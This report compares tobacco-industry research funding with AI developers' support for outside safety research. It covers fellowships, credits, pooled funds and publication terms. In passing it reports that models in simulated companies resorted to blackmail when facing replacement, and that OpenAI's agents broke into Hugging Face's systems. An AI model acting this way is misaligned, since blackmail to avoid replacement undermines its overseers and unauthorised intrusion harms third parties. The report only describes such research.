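# Industry-funded AI safety research and the lessons of tobacco-funded science

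## What did the tobacco industry's research councils pay for?

Industry-funded AI safety research is work on the risks of artificial intelligence that AI developers pay for or make possible. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, offer outside researchers fellowships, grants, computing time and access to their systems. Critics compare this arrangement with tobacco-funded science, though much of the resulting work may be technically good. American cigarette makers paid for university science for more than forty years to protect a product they privately had reason to think was making people ill.

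How far the comparison holds depends on what the tobacco money bought. Most of the money that went through the industry's main research council paid for ordinary biomedical research at good universities, and some recipients won Nobel prizes. Lawyers did pick some projects for their value in court, but bogus studies by hired scientists made up a smaller share of the work than is commonly believed.

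This report uses "doubt production" to mean funding or publicising research in order to make a known harm look unsettled. "Research capture" means that a field's questions, methods or conclusions have come to suit the industry it studies, whether or not anyone intended this. Tobacco is mainly a case of doubt production. It is unusually well documented because the companies' lawyers and publicists wrote down their purposes and litigation later made the files public.

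### The crisis of 1953 and the "Frank Statement"

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues, 2024) traces the medical evidence against cigarettes to a 1939 paper by the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, and to a 1950 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that confirmed the association between smoking and lung cancer. By the end of 1953 the cigarette companies faced a crisis, and they turned to Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the United States.

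John W. Hill, who ran the firm, had given up smoking for his health in the early 1940s. According to Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill did not think advertising could solve the problem, because everybody knows advertisers are self-interested, whereas science had a reputation for being disinterested. His staff considered personal attacks on the researchers and blanket assurances that cigarettes were safe, but dismissed both as shortsighted. They decided to try to control the science, which meant finding scientists who doubted the link with cancer, distrusted statistical methods, or already had another hypothesis about what causes cancer.

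On 4 January 1954 the companies addressed the public directly. Their "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" ran in some 400 newspapers across the country, the *New York Times* among them. They described concern for people's health as a basic duty, "paramount to every other consideration in our business", in the words that *Tobacco research funding addiction and entitlement* (2025) reprints, and they promised to aid research into all phases of tobacco use and health. To carry out the promise they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. ("The council" below means this body under either name.)

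The council was not very independent when it was founded. Hill & Knowlton housed it in the Empire State Building, one floor below its own offices, and supplied its executive director, according to an account that *The Parrot and the Igloo* quotes. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that the associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from the sugar industry's research foundation, which had been funding research that helped the sugar industry since 1943. By hiring him, the cigarette makers brought in someone who already knew the method from another industry.

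A 1954 Hill & Knowlton memo leaves little doubt that the firm's clients wanted to reassure the public. Its author wrote that this should be the underlying purpose of any activity at that stage, and that people should learn of "weighty scientific views which hold there is no proof" that smoking causes lung cancer. Science printed the passage in *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate*, a long investigation from April 1996. Forty years after the memo, the council's president, James Glenn, told Congress that these origins were "ancient history" which he could not verify.

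Producing doubt about a harm requires that the harm is already known, and there is some disagreement about when this one was. Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford, claims that scientists had reached a consensus by the mid-1950s, according to Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science* (2007). Kessler (2006), the federal judge in the government's case against the industry, dated it later in her opinion, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*. She found that the evidence grew between 1953 and 1964, but that consensus came only with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. By her dating, an honest scientist could still have asked for more evidence during the council's first decade. But she also found that the companies recognised the growing evidence internally while jointly denying it in public. The case against them in the 1950s therefore rests more on the gap between what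 they believed and what they told people than on the state of the science.

### Grants from the advisory board

Five tobacco companies supplied most of the council's money, in proportion to their revenues. Researchers applied for grants, a Scientific Advisory Board of outside scientists reviewed the applications, and the council paid for what the board recommended. A press report from the time, archived as *Tobacco industry group gives research grants* (2025), gives a fair idea of the early grants. Clarence Cook Little, the scientific director, announced 27 grants for new studies. Some concerned tobacco directly, including studies of the effects of nicotine and the social and psychological side of smoking. Others covered cancer that chemicals and viruses cause in germ-free animals, and environmental factors in the cancers of children and tuberculosis patients.

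The council promised its grantees complete scientific freedom and encouraged them to publish. By most accounts it kept the promise. Manfred Karnovsky, a Harvard biochemist who spent ten years on the board, told Science that undue pressure never came up. Peter Vogt of the Scripps Research Institute, a respected cancer virologist, compared the board favourably with the review panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Raymond Erikson of Harvard liked that the board favoured young scientists, who had trouble getting federal grants. Grantees gave similar reports. Inder Verma of the Salk Institute had applied because he respected the people on the board, and "didn't have big questions". These recollections come from people who benefited, and only a few board members returned the magazine's calls, but the recollections agree with what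 the industry's harshest critics concede.

*Science* reported that the council gave 1,038 researchers more than $243 million between 1954 and 1994, or about $234,000 each. That included $19.5 million in 1994 alone. In *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, a published conversation with the historian of physics Peter Galison, Proctor said that $450 million went through the council between 1954 and the 1990s and led to more than 7,000 papers. The conversation gives no breakdown of this much higher figure. The smaller figure covers only awards to researchers up to 1994, so overheads, lawyer-run projects and the council's last years might account for some of the gap, though this is a guess.

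Few institutions refused the council's money. Sheldon Sommers, a New York pathologist, remarked in *When researchers accept funding from the tobacco industry* (2024), an older article in the same archive, that Rockefeller University and some others had once not wanted it, but that no university or research institute still turned it down. Projects were then running at Harvard, Yale, Johns Hopkins and Berkeley, among other places. When the American Medical Association surveyed medical schools in 1992, 52 of the 95 that replied were taking some form of tobacco money.

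These scientists mostly studied oncogenes (genes that can turn a cell cancerous), cell receptors, gene regulation and molecular immunology. A journalist at *Science* later found little obvious connection between most of the grants and the health effects of smoking. The industry's own people had noticed this much earlier. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* quotes a 1958 document from the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers in which the writer complained that the board was supporting, "almost without exception", projects with no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the industry's lawyers at Covington & Burling described most of the research as diffuse, basic, and not designed to test the case against cigarettes.

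### The lawyers' special projects

Between 1966 and 1991, about $18 million also went to 139 "special projects", which tobacco companies and their attorneys chose without the board's review. Glenn told Congress that the council had "merely acted as the administrative agent", passing on the companies' money. Ernest Pepples, a leading attorney at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1978 internal document that these projects served to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry in lawsuits or before legislators.

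In 1992 another federal judge, H. Lee Sarokin, reviewed some of the 1,500 documents that a cigarette maker was withholding from a smoker who had sued it. He noted that the council's ordinary grants were "generally unrelated to the core health issues", while the special projects were "directly relevant to the hazards of smoking". He thought the companies had lawyers commission the sensitive research because they believed attorney-client privilege would let them withhold any bad results.

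The special projects cost about 7 per cent of what the council gave in ordinary grants, so measured by budget, the programme was overwhelmingly independent. But its independence was greatest where the results could not hurt the sponsor, which seems the most instructive feature of the arrangement. The industry kept its lawyers involved in the questions that mattered most to its business. Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes Kessler as saying that the lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake".

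Theodor Sterling, an epidemiologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, received $5.8 million in special-project money between 1968 and 1990, nearly a third of the total and more than any other recipient. He reviewed statistical analyses of the causes of lung cancer and argued that the Surgeon General and others had vastly overestimated the deaths from tobacco. The cardiologist Stanton Glantz and his co-authors, who studied leaked industry papers, charged that Sterling's work concentrated on factors that could confound the association between smoking and disease. Sterling rejected this, telling Science that his investigations had been entirely independent and that until recently he had "no idea" that lawyers were involved or that his work was a special project.

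He may well have been telling the truth, but that would not help the industry's case much. Confounding is a real problem in epidemiology, and somebody ought to look for it. A lawyer who wants more of this work need only find someone already inclined to do it and pay him for the next twenty years, without having to tell him why.

### Three uses of the money

The tobacco industry used research money to contest the evidence of harm, study other causes of disease, and gain credibility. The same grant could serve more than one of these purposes, but they required different things of the science.

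Critics thought Sterling's projects were meant to contest the evidence. More recently, *Social Studies of Science and denialism* lists among the industry's methods pseudo-studies that the industry funded to contradict the epidemiology. A council could also contest an honest study after it came out. Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist at the health-care organisation Kaiser Permanente, used a council grant to compare heart disease in smokers and nonsmokers, and in 1979 he reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that smokers had more of it. The council had not stopped him, but it took the unusual step of issuing a press release, which insisted that his study had not suggested cause and effect and that smoking might or might not be hazardous. Friedman thought Glantz exaggerated in claiming that the council had "trashed" him, but he called the release inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased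 funder and said he would have difficulty taking the council's money again.

If Proctor's reading of the basic research is right, far more of the budget went to studying other causes of disease. Proctor, who calls this "distraction research", describes most of it in *Cigarette Disinformation* (2014) as "solid empirical science but off topic", with viral and genetic causes among the favourite subjects. The industry also paid for studies of asbestos, air pollution, radon, carpet fumes, workplace exposures and even bird-keeping. These are all respectable subjects, and several are real hazards, but smoking causes about 90 per cent of lung cancer, as Galison pointed out to Proctor. Truthfully listing a dozen other causes without the percentages will leave an audience knowing less than before.

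The bias is therefore visible only across the whole portfolio of grants, as Proctor says explicitly, and checking papers one at a time will not reveal it. He describes the council's attitude as "Publish whatever you want", and says it generally did not interfere with the work once it had made a grant. The bias entered earlier, when somebody decided which problems to fund. Philosophers of science have since built a formal model of this effect, under the name industrial distraction. As evidence of the intention behind the portfolio, Proctor relies on internal documents that describe the council as a "front", a "shield" and "a successful defensive operation".

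Glenn, however, told Congress that basic research was the best route to understanding the diseases that go with smoking, and plenty of cancer biologists with no tobacco money would have agreed that basic research was valuable. It is also not clear that the council pulled anyone away from studying cigarettes. A molecular biologist who won a grant for work on oncogenes would presumably have continued that work with somebody else's money, or with less. Proctor thinks the effect on science went further, and credits the industry with helping to found behavioural genetics. But where the money merely supported what a laboratory was already doing, the distraction must have worked mainly on the public, juries and legislators, who heard that research into the causes of cancer was continuing and naturally concluded that the question was still open.

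That effect overlaps with the purchase of credibility, which required good science. Proctor counts at least ten Nobel prizes among scholars the council had funded, and at least 26 laureates who took tobacco money from any source. According to Proctor, Stanley Prusiner, who won in 1997 for his work on prions, got most of his funding from R. J. Reynolds. Elsewhere Proctor writes that ten Nobel prizes "were the result" of distraction research, but his count doesn't establish that, because a laureate who once had a tobacco grant may not owe the prize to it. Baruj Benacerraf, one of three laureates whom Glenn named to Congress as grantees, denied that there was any evidence he had personally received council money, which had supported members of his department. Proctor has also been an expert witness in tobacco litigation, so he is a participant in the dispute as well as its historian. His main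 claim, that the programme produced serious and successful science, doesn't depend on the exact number, and the industry made the same claim.

The industry often cited its ties to respected scientists and institutions. Glenn listed half a dozen eminent medical institutions in his testimony. Companies named board members, grantees and their universities in defending wrongful-death suits. In 1990 a class of fifth graders in New York wrote to R. J. Reynolds about the dangers of smoking. The company replied to their principal that the industry had set up the council in a sincere attempt to find out what harm smoking might do, and that despite all the research scientists still did not know the cause of the diseases in question. Kenneth Warner, a health economist at the University of Michigan, called the aim "innocence by association". A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded in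 1994 that the council, "without interfering directly" in anybody's research, had exploited the reputations of the scientists it paid. The hospital then barred its staff from taking the money.

Some of the scientists came to agree. Harold Varmus, who later ran the NIH, had used a council grant for oncogene research from 1984 to 1986, when his laboratory was deeply in debt. He acknowledged that the complaint about industry exploiting researchers' names "has legitimacy". Sydney Brenner saw no problem. Philip Morris had promised his new institute in California $15 million a year for 15 years, nearly as much in total as the council had given out in its first four decades (without adjusting for inflation). Brenner had emphysema, which he said was almost certainly caused by tobacco, but he regarded the money as a gift whose only condition was to do good work.

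The industry's credibility also gave it access to government research. When the National Cancer Institute set out to develop a less hazardous cigarette, it invited industry representatives onto the planning committee.

### Hans Selye and the science of stress

The career of Hans Selye (1907–1982), the endocrinologist most responsible for the modern idea of stress, shows all three uses at once. *Stress in health and disease* (Uchakin, Hellewell and Stowe, 2023) credits him with more than 1,700 articles, some 40 books and 17 Nobel nominations, though he never won. He had already published his founding paper in *Nature* in 1936 when William Shinn, an attorney at the industry's law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, wrote a memo in 1966 on how Selye could be useful (Microwave News, *Hans Selye*).

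If stress causes heart disease and cancer, a tobacco company defending a lawsuit can point to it as another possible cause of a smoker's heart attack. Stress also gave people a reason to smoke. According to The Rheumatologist, the companies liked to present a cigarette as a scientifically approved "diversion" that could keep harmful stress away.

In *The "father of stress" meets "big tobacco"*, Petticrew and Lee (2011) found from industry documents that the stress researcher Hans Selye had received extensive tobacco funding, and that the industry used his research in litigation to argue that smoking did not cause heart disease or cancer. Petticrew said in a radio story carried by WNIN (2014) that industry lawyers vetted the content of Selye's papers, agreed on their wording, and suggested things for him to comment on. In the version on KPBS (2014), he called the industry "a major funder and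 stimulant" of stress research in general, including the work on the hard-driving "Type A" personality. In 1977 Selye appeared in an industry promotional film with the psychologist Hans Eysenck, who also received tobacco money. According to Mind Hacks' *The concept of stress sponsored by big tobacco* (2014), the film promoted the idea that there was a controversy over whether smoking causes cancer.

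Selye's case is worse than the typical grant, because lawyers agreed the wording of his papers, whereas a board that funds a virologist may leave him alone. But Selye was already distinguished, and had held a view convenient to the industry for decades, when it began paying and promoting him. The industry did not invent the stress theory or bribe him into believing it. None of this shows that his physiology was wrong, and medical researchers still study stress. The documents don't show how prominent stress would have become as an explanation for heart disease without the cigarette makers' money. Outsiders learned of the relationship only in 2002, twenty years after Selye's death, when a library at the University of California, San Francisco opened the industry's papers to the public. Until then, they had weighed his views on smoking without knowing about the lawyers.

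### The end of the councils and the Kessler judgment

Litigation in the 1990s brought the council to an end. In 1998 American states and the cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which ordered the dissolution of the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute (the industry's lobbying arm) and the Center for Indoor Air Research (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*). The Center had paid for studies of second-hand smoke and other possible problems with indoor air.

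The federal government sued the following year under the racketeering statute, which Congress had written with organised crime in mind. The trial opened in September 2004 before Judge Gladys Kessler, without a jury, and she gave judgment on 17 August 2006, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The trial lasted nine months. Her opinion contained more than 4,000 findings of fact and concluded that the government had proved its case by "overwhelming evidence", a phrase she repeated in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016). She found a scheme to defraud consumers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged.

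She found that over about fifty years, different companies at different times had "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents to protect their public positions, fend off lawsuits and avoid regulation. Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) reproduces the finding. Much of that conduct took place inside the companies and did not involve university grants. But she treated the council as part of the enterprise, and long sections of her opinion cover its public relations work and the lawyers' role in the special projects. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* forbade the companies to reconstitute the "form or function" of the council or of the two bodies dissolved with it. An appeals court upheld her finding of liability and almost all of her remedies in 2009, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free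 Kids records, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year.

Tobacco companies kept funding science after the councils closed. Philip Morris started its own external grant programme, and in 2017 its international sister company set up a foundation with close to $1 billion. Braun and colleagues counted 3,186 articles with tobacco funding between 2008 and early 2022. Chemistry had the largest share and public health less than 2 per cent. This resembles the old pattern, but subject counts alone can't distinguish distraction from product development. China's state tobacco company paid for over a third of the articles, and a firm that grows and processes a crop has ordinary reasons to fund chemistry.

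A memo from May 1972 is better evidence about the old council than counts are. Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, wrote it to the institute's president. Kessler later quoted it in her findings, and SourceWatch reprints the passage. Panzer wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had defended itself with a single "holding strategy". Its parts included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", defending the public's right to smoke, and "encouraging objective scientific research". Even in tobacco, good science and the production of doubt were not opposites. Panzer listed both as parts of the same strategy and evidently saw no tension between them.

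## What do AI developers pay outside researchers to do, and on what terms?

The tobacco council's ordinary grants mostly went to work with no direct bearing on cigarettes. AI developers' safety programmes for outsiders mostly support research on the hazards of AI models themselves, such as models that deceive their users, help criminals, or take actions nobody asked for. But in some of these programmes, the sponsor is more closely involved in the research than the council was in its grantees' work. In the largest AI fellowship, the company's staff suggest and supervise the projects.

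AI developers support outside safety research through fellowships, credits for using their models, pooled funds, gifts and contracts. The form of support largely determines how much say the company keeps over the research.

### Fellowships

A fellowship pays one person to do research full-time for a few months. The company funding it usually keeps a lot of control, because it can choose the person, set the range of topics, and supply a mentor who sees the work as it develops.

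Anthropic says its fellowship programme has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Each fellow spends four months on an empirical question in line with the company's research priorities. Anthropic's researchers propose projects, and the fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. The areas include scalable oversight (supervising models that may be more capable than their supervisors), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it).

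Anthropic pays its fellows well. Its job description for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026 lists a stipend of $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. A later listing, the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, gives the same amounts. Over four months, this comes to roughly $66,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing. If all 200 fellows had these terms, Anthropic would have spent about $25 million on them, though earlier cohorts may have cost less. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, offers $8,400 a month in its own Astra fellowship, about half Anthropic's rate, with a similar computing budget. Constellation also manages the applications and interviews for Anthropic, so an outside body does at least some of the selection.

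Fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs (interfaces that let any paying customer send requests to a model). They generally don't get to examine what Anthropic has not released.

Some of the fellows' results are unflattering to the industry, Anthropic included. One project put 16 leading models into simulated companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information. When the models faced replacement or a conflict of goals, models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. Anthropic now uses this project to advertise the fellowship. Other results directly help the sponsor. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic says the method became a key component of its own products' safeguards, so in that case the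 fellowship worked partly as product development.

Anthropic wants fellows to produce something public, typically a paper, and over 65 per cent have published work from their fellowship. The company says that over 80 per cent of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers. Most of the unpublished projects probably failed or aren't finished. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has suppressed any, but an outsider would have trouble telling a suppressed project from a failed one. Anthropic does not state on its programme pages whether it must approve a paper, but it would learn little more from a formal review, since a mentor on its payroll has followed the project from the start. Over 35 per cent of past fellows later joined the company.

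Counting fellows may soon overstate the amount of safety research. A September 2026 notice from USC Viterbi's engineering careers office lists five tracks for the January 2027 intake: safety; security; economics and policy; "ML Systems & Performance"; and reinforcement learning, a method of training models by reward (USC Viterbi 2026). Work in the last two could as easily make models more capable as make them safer.

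OpenAI's equivalent is newer, and the company has said less about it. OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship on 6 April as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Its priority areas include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, the oversight of AI agents and "high-severity misuse domains". Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support, credits and mentoring from OpenAI staff, and can work at Constellation alongside other fellows. OpenAI did not state the amount of the stipend in the announcement, but referred applicants to the application form. Each fellow should produce a substantial output, such as a paper, dataset or benchmark (a standard test for models), by the end of the programme.

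OpenAI's fellows do not get access to its internal systems either. They work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, according to Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness*. The company did not say in its announcement whether mentors propose the projects or whether it reviews papers before publication. The first cohort is still at work, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results.

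Hours before OpenAI announced the fellowship, *The New Yorker* published an investigation of the company by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Farrow pointed out the coincidence on social media. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the two journalists reported that OpenAI had dissolved its AGI-readiness team and its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. They also reported that OpenAI had dropped safety from the list of its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, a company representative answered, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." OpenAI had not publicly responded to the specific claims when The Next Web's article appeared.

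The coincidence is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, because a programme with a partner organisation, a workspace and a fixed calendar takes more than a morning to arrange. OpenAI could still have chosen the day, since it knew that the journalists were working on their story. The closures were already public by then. OpenAI had disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, the AGI-readiness team that October, and the Mission Alignment team in February 2026. The Superalignment Fast Grants, which OpenAI offered to outside researchers in 2023–24, have also ended, and Leike is now one of the mentors for Anthropic's fellows.

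More importantly, the fellowship's published terms don't allow it to do what those teams did. Its researchers are temporary and have no internal access, so they are in no position to examine a model before release or object to a launch. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* notes that such fellows typically have no direct authority over products, and that OpenAI gave no details of how their findings would affect product decisions.

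Google and Google DeepMind also take on student researchers and fellows, though these programs are closer to internships than to external safety research. Participants spend several months on the companies' own research teams, working on many AI topics, including safety. Campus Technology describes the programs only in general terms.

### Credits and model access

A compute grant gives a researcher computing time, or credits for using a company's models. It is worth less to the researcher than the same amount of money, because it can't pay a salary or be spent with a competitor, and it probably costs the company less than its face value. The company doesn't supervise the research, but it keeps control of the models being studied.

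The amounts vary a good deal. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year. An Anthropic fellow's computing budget comes to about that much every two days. OpenAI suggests topics ranging from alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims people intend) to fairness and misuse, and it invites proposals on other questions. Its staff review applications four times a year, and their criteria include whether a project fits the programme's "objectives and research priorities", according to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program provides free credits for safety and alignment research but no access to nonpublic or experimental models.

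Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller developer, has been more generous. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The credits are for safety research on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. The company listed some directions it found promising and left the list incomplete "on purpose" so that researchers could bring their own. It had recently released two open-weight models, so it has an obvious interest in research that makes such models safer to release, as do outsiders who care about safety.

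OpenAI's rules on publication are liberal. Its *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes research on the company's API, including on the weaknesses and biases of its models, and does not mention prior approval. An older version, preserved by the terms-of-service archive ToS;DR, invited researchers to notify OpenAI before publishing but said they didn't have to. The company asks researchers to report security problems immediately, and it reserves the right to take "appropriate actions to protect our users" in response to papers on security or misuse. Asking to hear about security flaws before criminals do is normal practice in computer security.

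The usage policies give the company more power than the publication policy does. Researchers who receive credits must still follow them, and OpenAI tells safety researchers who are warned or lose access by mistake to file an appeal. This is a problem for some of the most relevant work, because testing whether a model will help with a crime can look a lot like trying to commit one. Anthropic also requires scientists who receive credits through a separate scheme to follow its usage policies, and applies its standard enforcement when an organisation's prompts break the rules too often.

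A company can keep even more control when it lends researchers an unreleased model. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to test forthcoming models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let the company read the researchers' prompts and the models' answers to enforce its conditions, and withdraw any feature without notice. Researchers could use the models only for safety research and could not train other models on the outputs, but they did not have to give OpenAI feedback. The terms gave OpenAI no veto over papers, but they would have let it watch an experiment in progress and end it by switching off the model.

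### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and a separate body awards it. Donors decide whether to contribute and may have a say in the fund's general purpose, but they need not approve individual projects. How much control they give up depends on who runs the fund. The tobacco council was a pooled fund.

The AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and has raised a little over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The same four companies founded the Forum, an industry body. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, "independently" administered the fund for the first round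 of grants in 2024.

Meridian, the fund's administrator, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so the Forum has managed the fund directly ever since. There is no sign that the Forum wanted more control, but an organisation that the donors founded now runs the grants. For the second round, announced in December 2025, it chose from more than 100 proposals through what the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* calls "a rigorous review process". It plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

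The fund has at least paid for work on a hazard that could embarrass its donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the fund's support for the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that tests whether leading models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses. Evidence that a model could give such help is bad publicity for its developer and may invite regulation.

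The Alignment Project is larger and less directly tied to the companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, several British public funders, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each.

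OpenAI's publicly reported share was £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about a fifth of the total. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would only pay for more of the projects that the institute had already vetted. This separates the donor from the selection of projects more than any fellowship does, because reviewers had assessed the proposals before the grant was announced. But it applies only to that round, and OpenAI made no similar statement about future rounds, when applicants will know who the donors are.

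In the same announcement, OpenAI said that companies like itself were in a "unique position" to pursue research that needs the newest models and large amounts of computing, while independent teams could explore conceptual and theoretical ideas, in which "labs do not retain a comparative advantage". The fund covers subjects such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. This division of labour makes sense, since a university can't afford to train a leading model. But it leaves the companies to study their own newest systems, where a bad result would do them the most harm. The companies are partly responsible for this, because they decide who else gets access to those systems.

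### Gifts and contracts

An unrestricted gift leaves the recipient free to spend the money on anything within its mission, though the giver chooses the recipient and decides whether to give again. A contract, at the other extreme, lets the company define the task, and may also settle who owns the results and who may talk about them. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. OpenAI needed an answer to a specific question about its own product, which an unrestricted gift could not have guaranteed.

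Even when a gift is unrestricted, the funder has some influence over what it supports. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has a fund for community organisations, and the Associated Press (2025) reported that grantees could use the money however they chose. But the fund had invited applications for projects that support AI literacy, strengthen civic life or create economic opportunity, and applicants presumably described themselves in those terms. In October 2026 the fund gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). None of these grants are for safety research, though they could easily be miscounted as safety funding.

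The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme does cover safety, and it could soon be much larger than the company schemes. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. His essay, *Resilience in the age of AI*, named four areas: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. It did not say how much would go to each. Under model safety, Zaremba called for independent institutions to evaluate models, which would mean the Foundation paying for scrutiny of its own subsidiary. He promised to name the recipients soon, but in autumn 2026 the Foundation still linked to his essay as the latest news of the programme.

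In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million to an international research network on children and AI. Under the charter it signed, research teams keep control of their conclusions, and the findings will come out even if they are negative or inconclusive, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic makes a comparable promise in the public descriptions of its fellowship, though either could easily do so.

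### The published terms compared

"Not stated" in the table means the funder gives no rule in its announcement or on its main programme page. The agreements that researchers sign may well contain a rule.

| Programme | What researchers receive | Who picks the topics | Who picks the people | Who may publish | What the company sees beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Stipend (sum not stated), credits, mentoring; no internal access | OpenAI sets priority areas; choice of project not stated | OpenAI | Fellows must produce a substantial output; approval rule not stated | Mentors work closely with fellows; formal review not stated |
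| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, mentoring; mainly public models | Anthropic mentors propose; fellows choose and adapt | Constellation runs applications and interviews; final say not stated | Fellows aim for a public output; approval rule not stated | Mentors work closely with fellows; formal review not stated |
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in credits for public models | Researchers, subject to fit with OpenAI's priorities | OpenAI | Researchers; no approval rule | The proposal, and any security flaws found |
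| AI Safety Fund | Grants from a pool of just over $10 million | Frontier Model Forum sets the scope | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million; optional computing and expert support | Researchers, within the fund's remit | AI Security Institute, after expert review | No rule in OpenAI's announcement | No rule in OpenAI's announcement |
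| OpenAI Foundation, AI Resilience | Share of more than $130 million across four areas | Foundation sets the areas | Foundation; process not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI grant for research on children | Share of $2 million | The charter's research programme | Not stated | Research teams, including negative results | Not stated |

Most of the gaps are in the last two columns. For example, a reader can find out an Anthropic fellow's weekly pay, but not whether the company could stop the fellow from publishing a paper.

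### Company money beside other money

There seems to be no reliable total for AI safety funding, so nobody can say with much confidence what share comes from companies. One of the few attempts at a total, Klein's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* (2026), put new announcements in the first quarter of 2026 at over $200 million. But the article appeared on the blog of a firm that sells grant-writing software, and more than half of its total seems to be made up of $60 million from Google's charitable arm for AI projects of all kinds and $55 million for the AI work of an American standards agency.

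Individual grants give a rough idea of the proportions. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, about three times what the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its donors since 2023. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the fund was one of FAR.AI's principal supporters, and the others were philanthropic or academic bodies such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The clearest figure for government funding is the Alignment Project's £27 million, but it includes money from companies and philanthropists, and only OpenAI's contribution is easy to separate.

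Judging by this handful of grants, independent safety organisations have so far relied mainly on philanthropy, while the companies have spent more on individual researchers. This conclusion is tentative, and it leaves out the value of model access, which no one records as a donation in their accounts.

The OpenAI Foundation makes it harder to distinguish company funding from charity. Its $130 million is already more than half of what the tobacco council gave researchers in its first four decades, without adjusting for inflation, though only some of it will go to model safety. Zaremba wrote that the Foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion across its programmes within a year, and $25 billion in resilience and medical research in the longer run. This money is legally charitable, but the Foundation controls an AI developer and owns a large part of it, so it seems more sensible to count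 it as company funding in a comparison with tobacco money.

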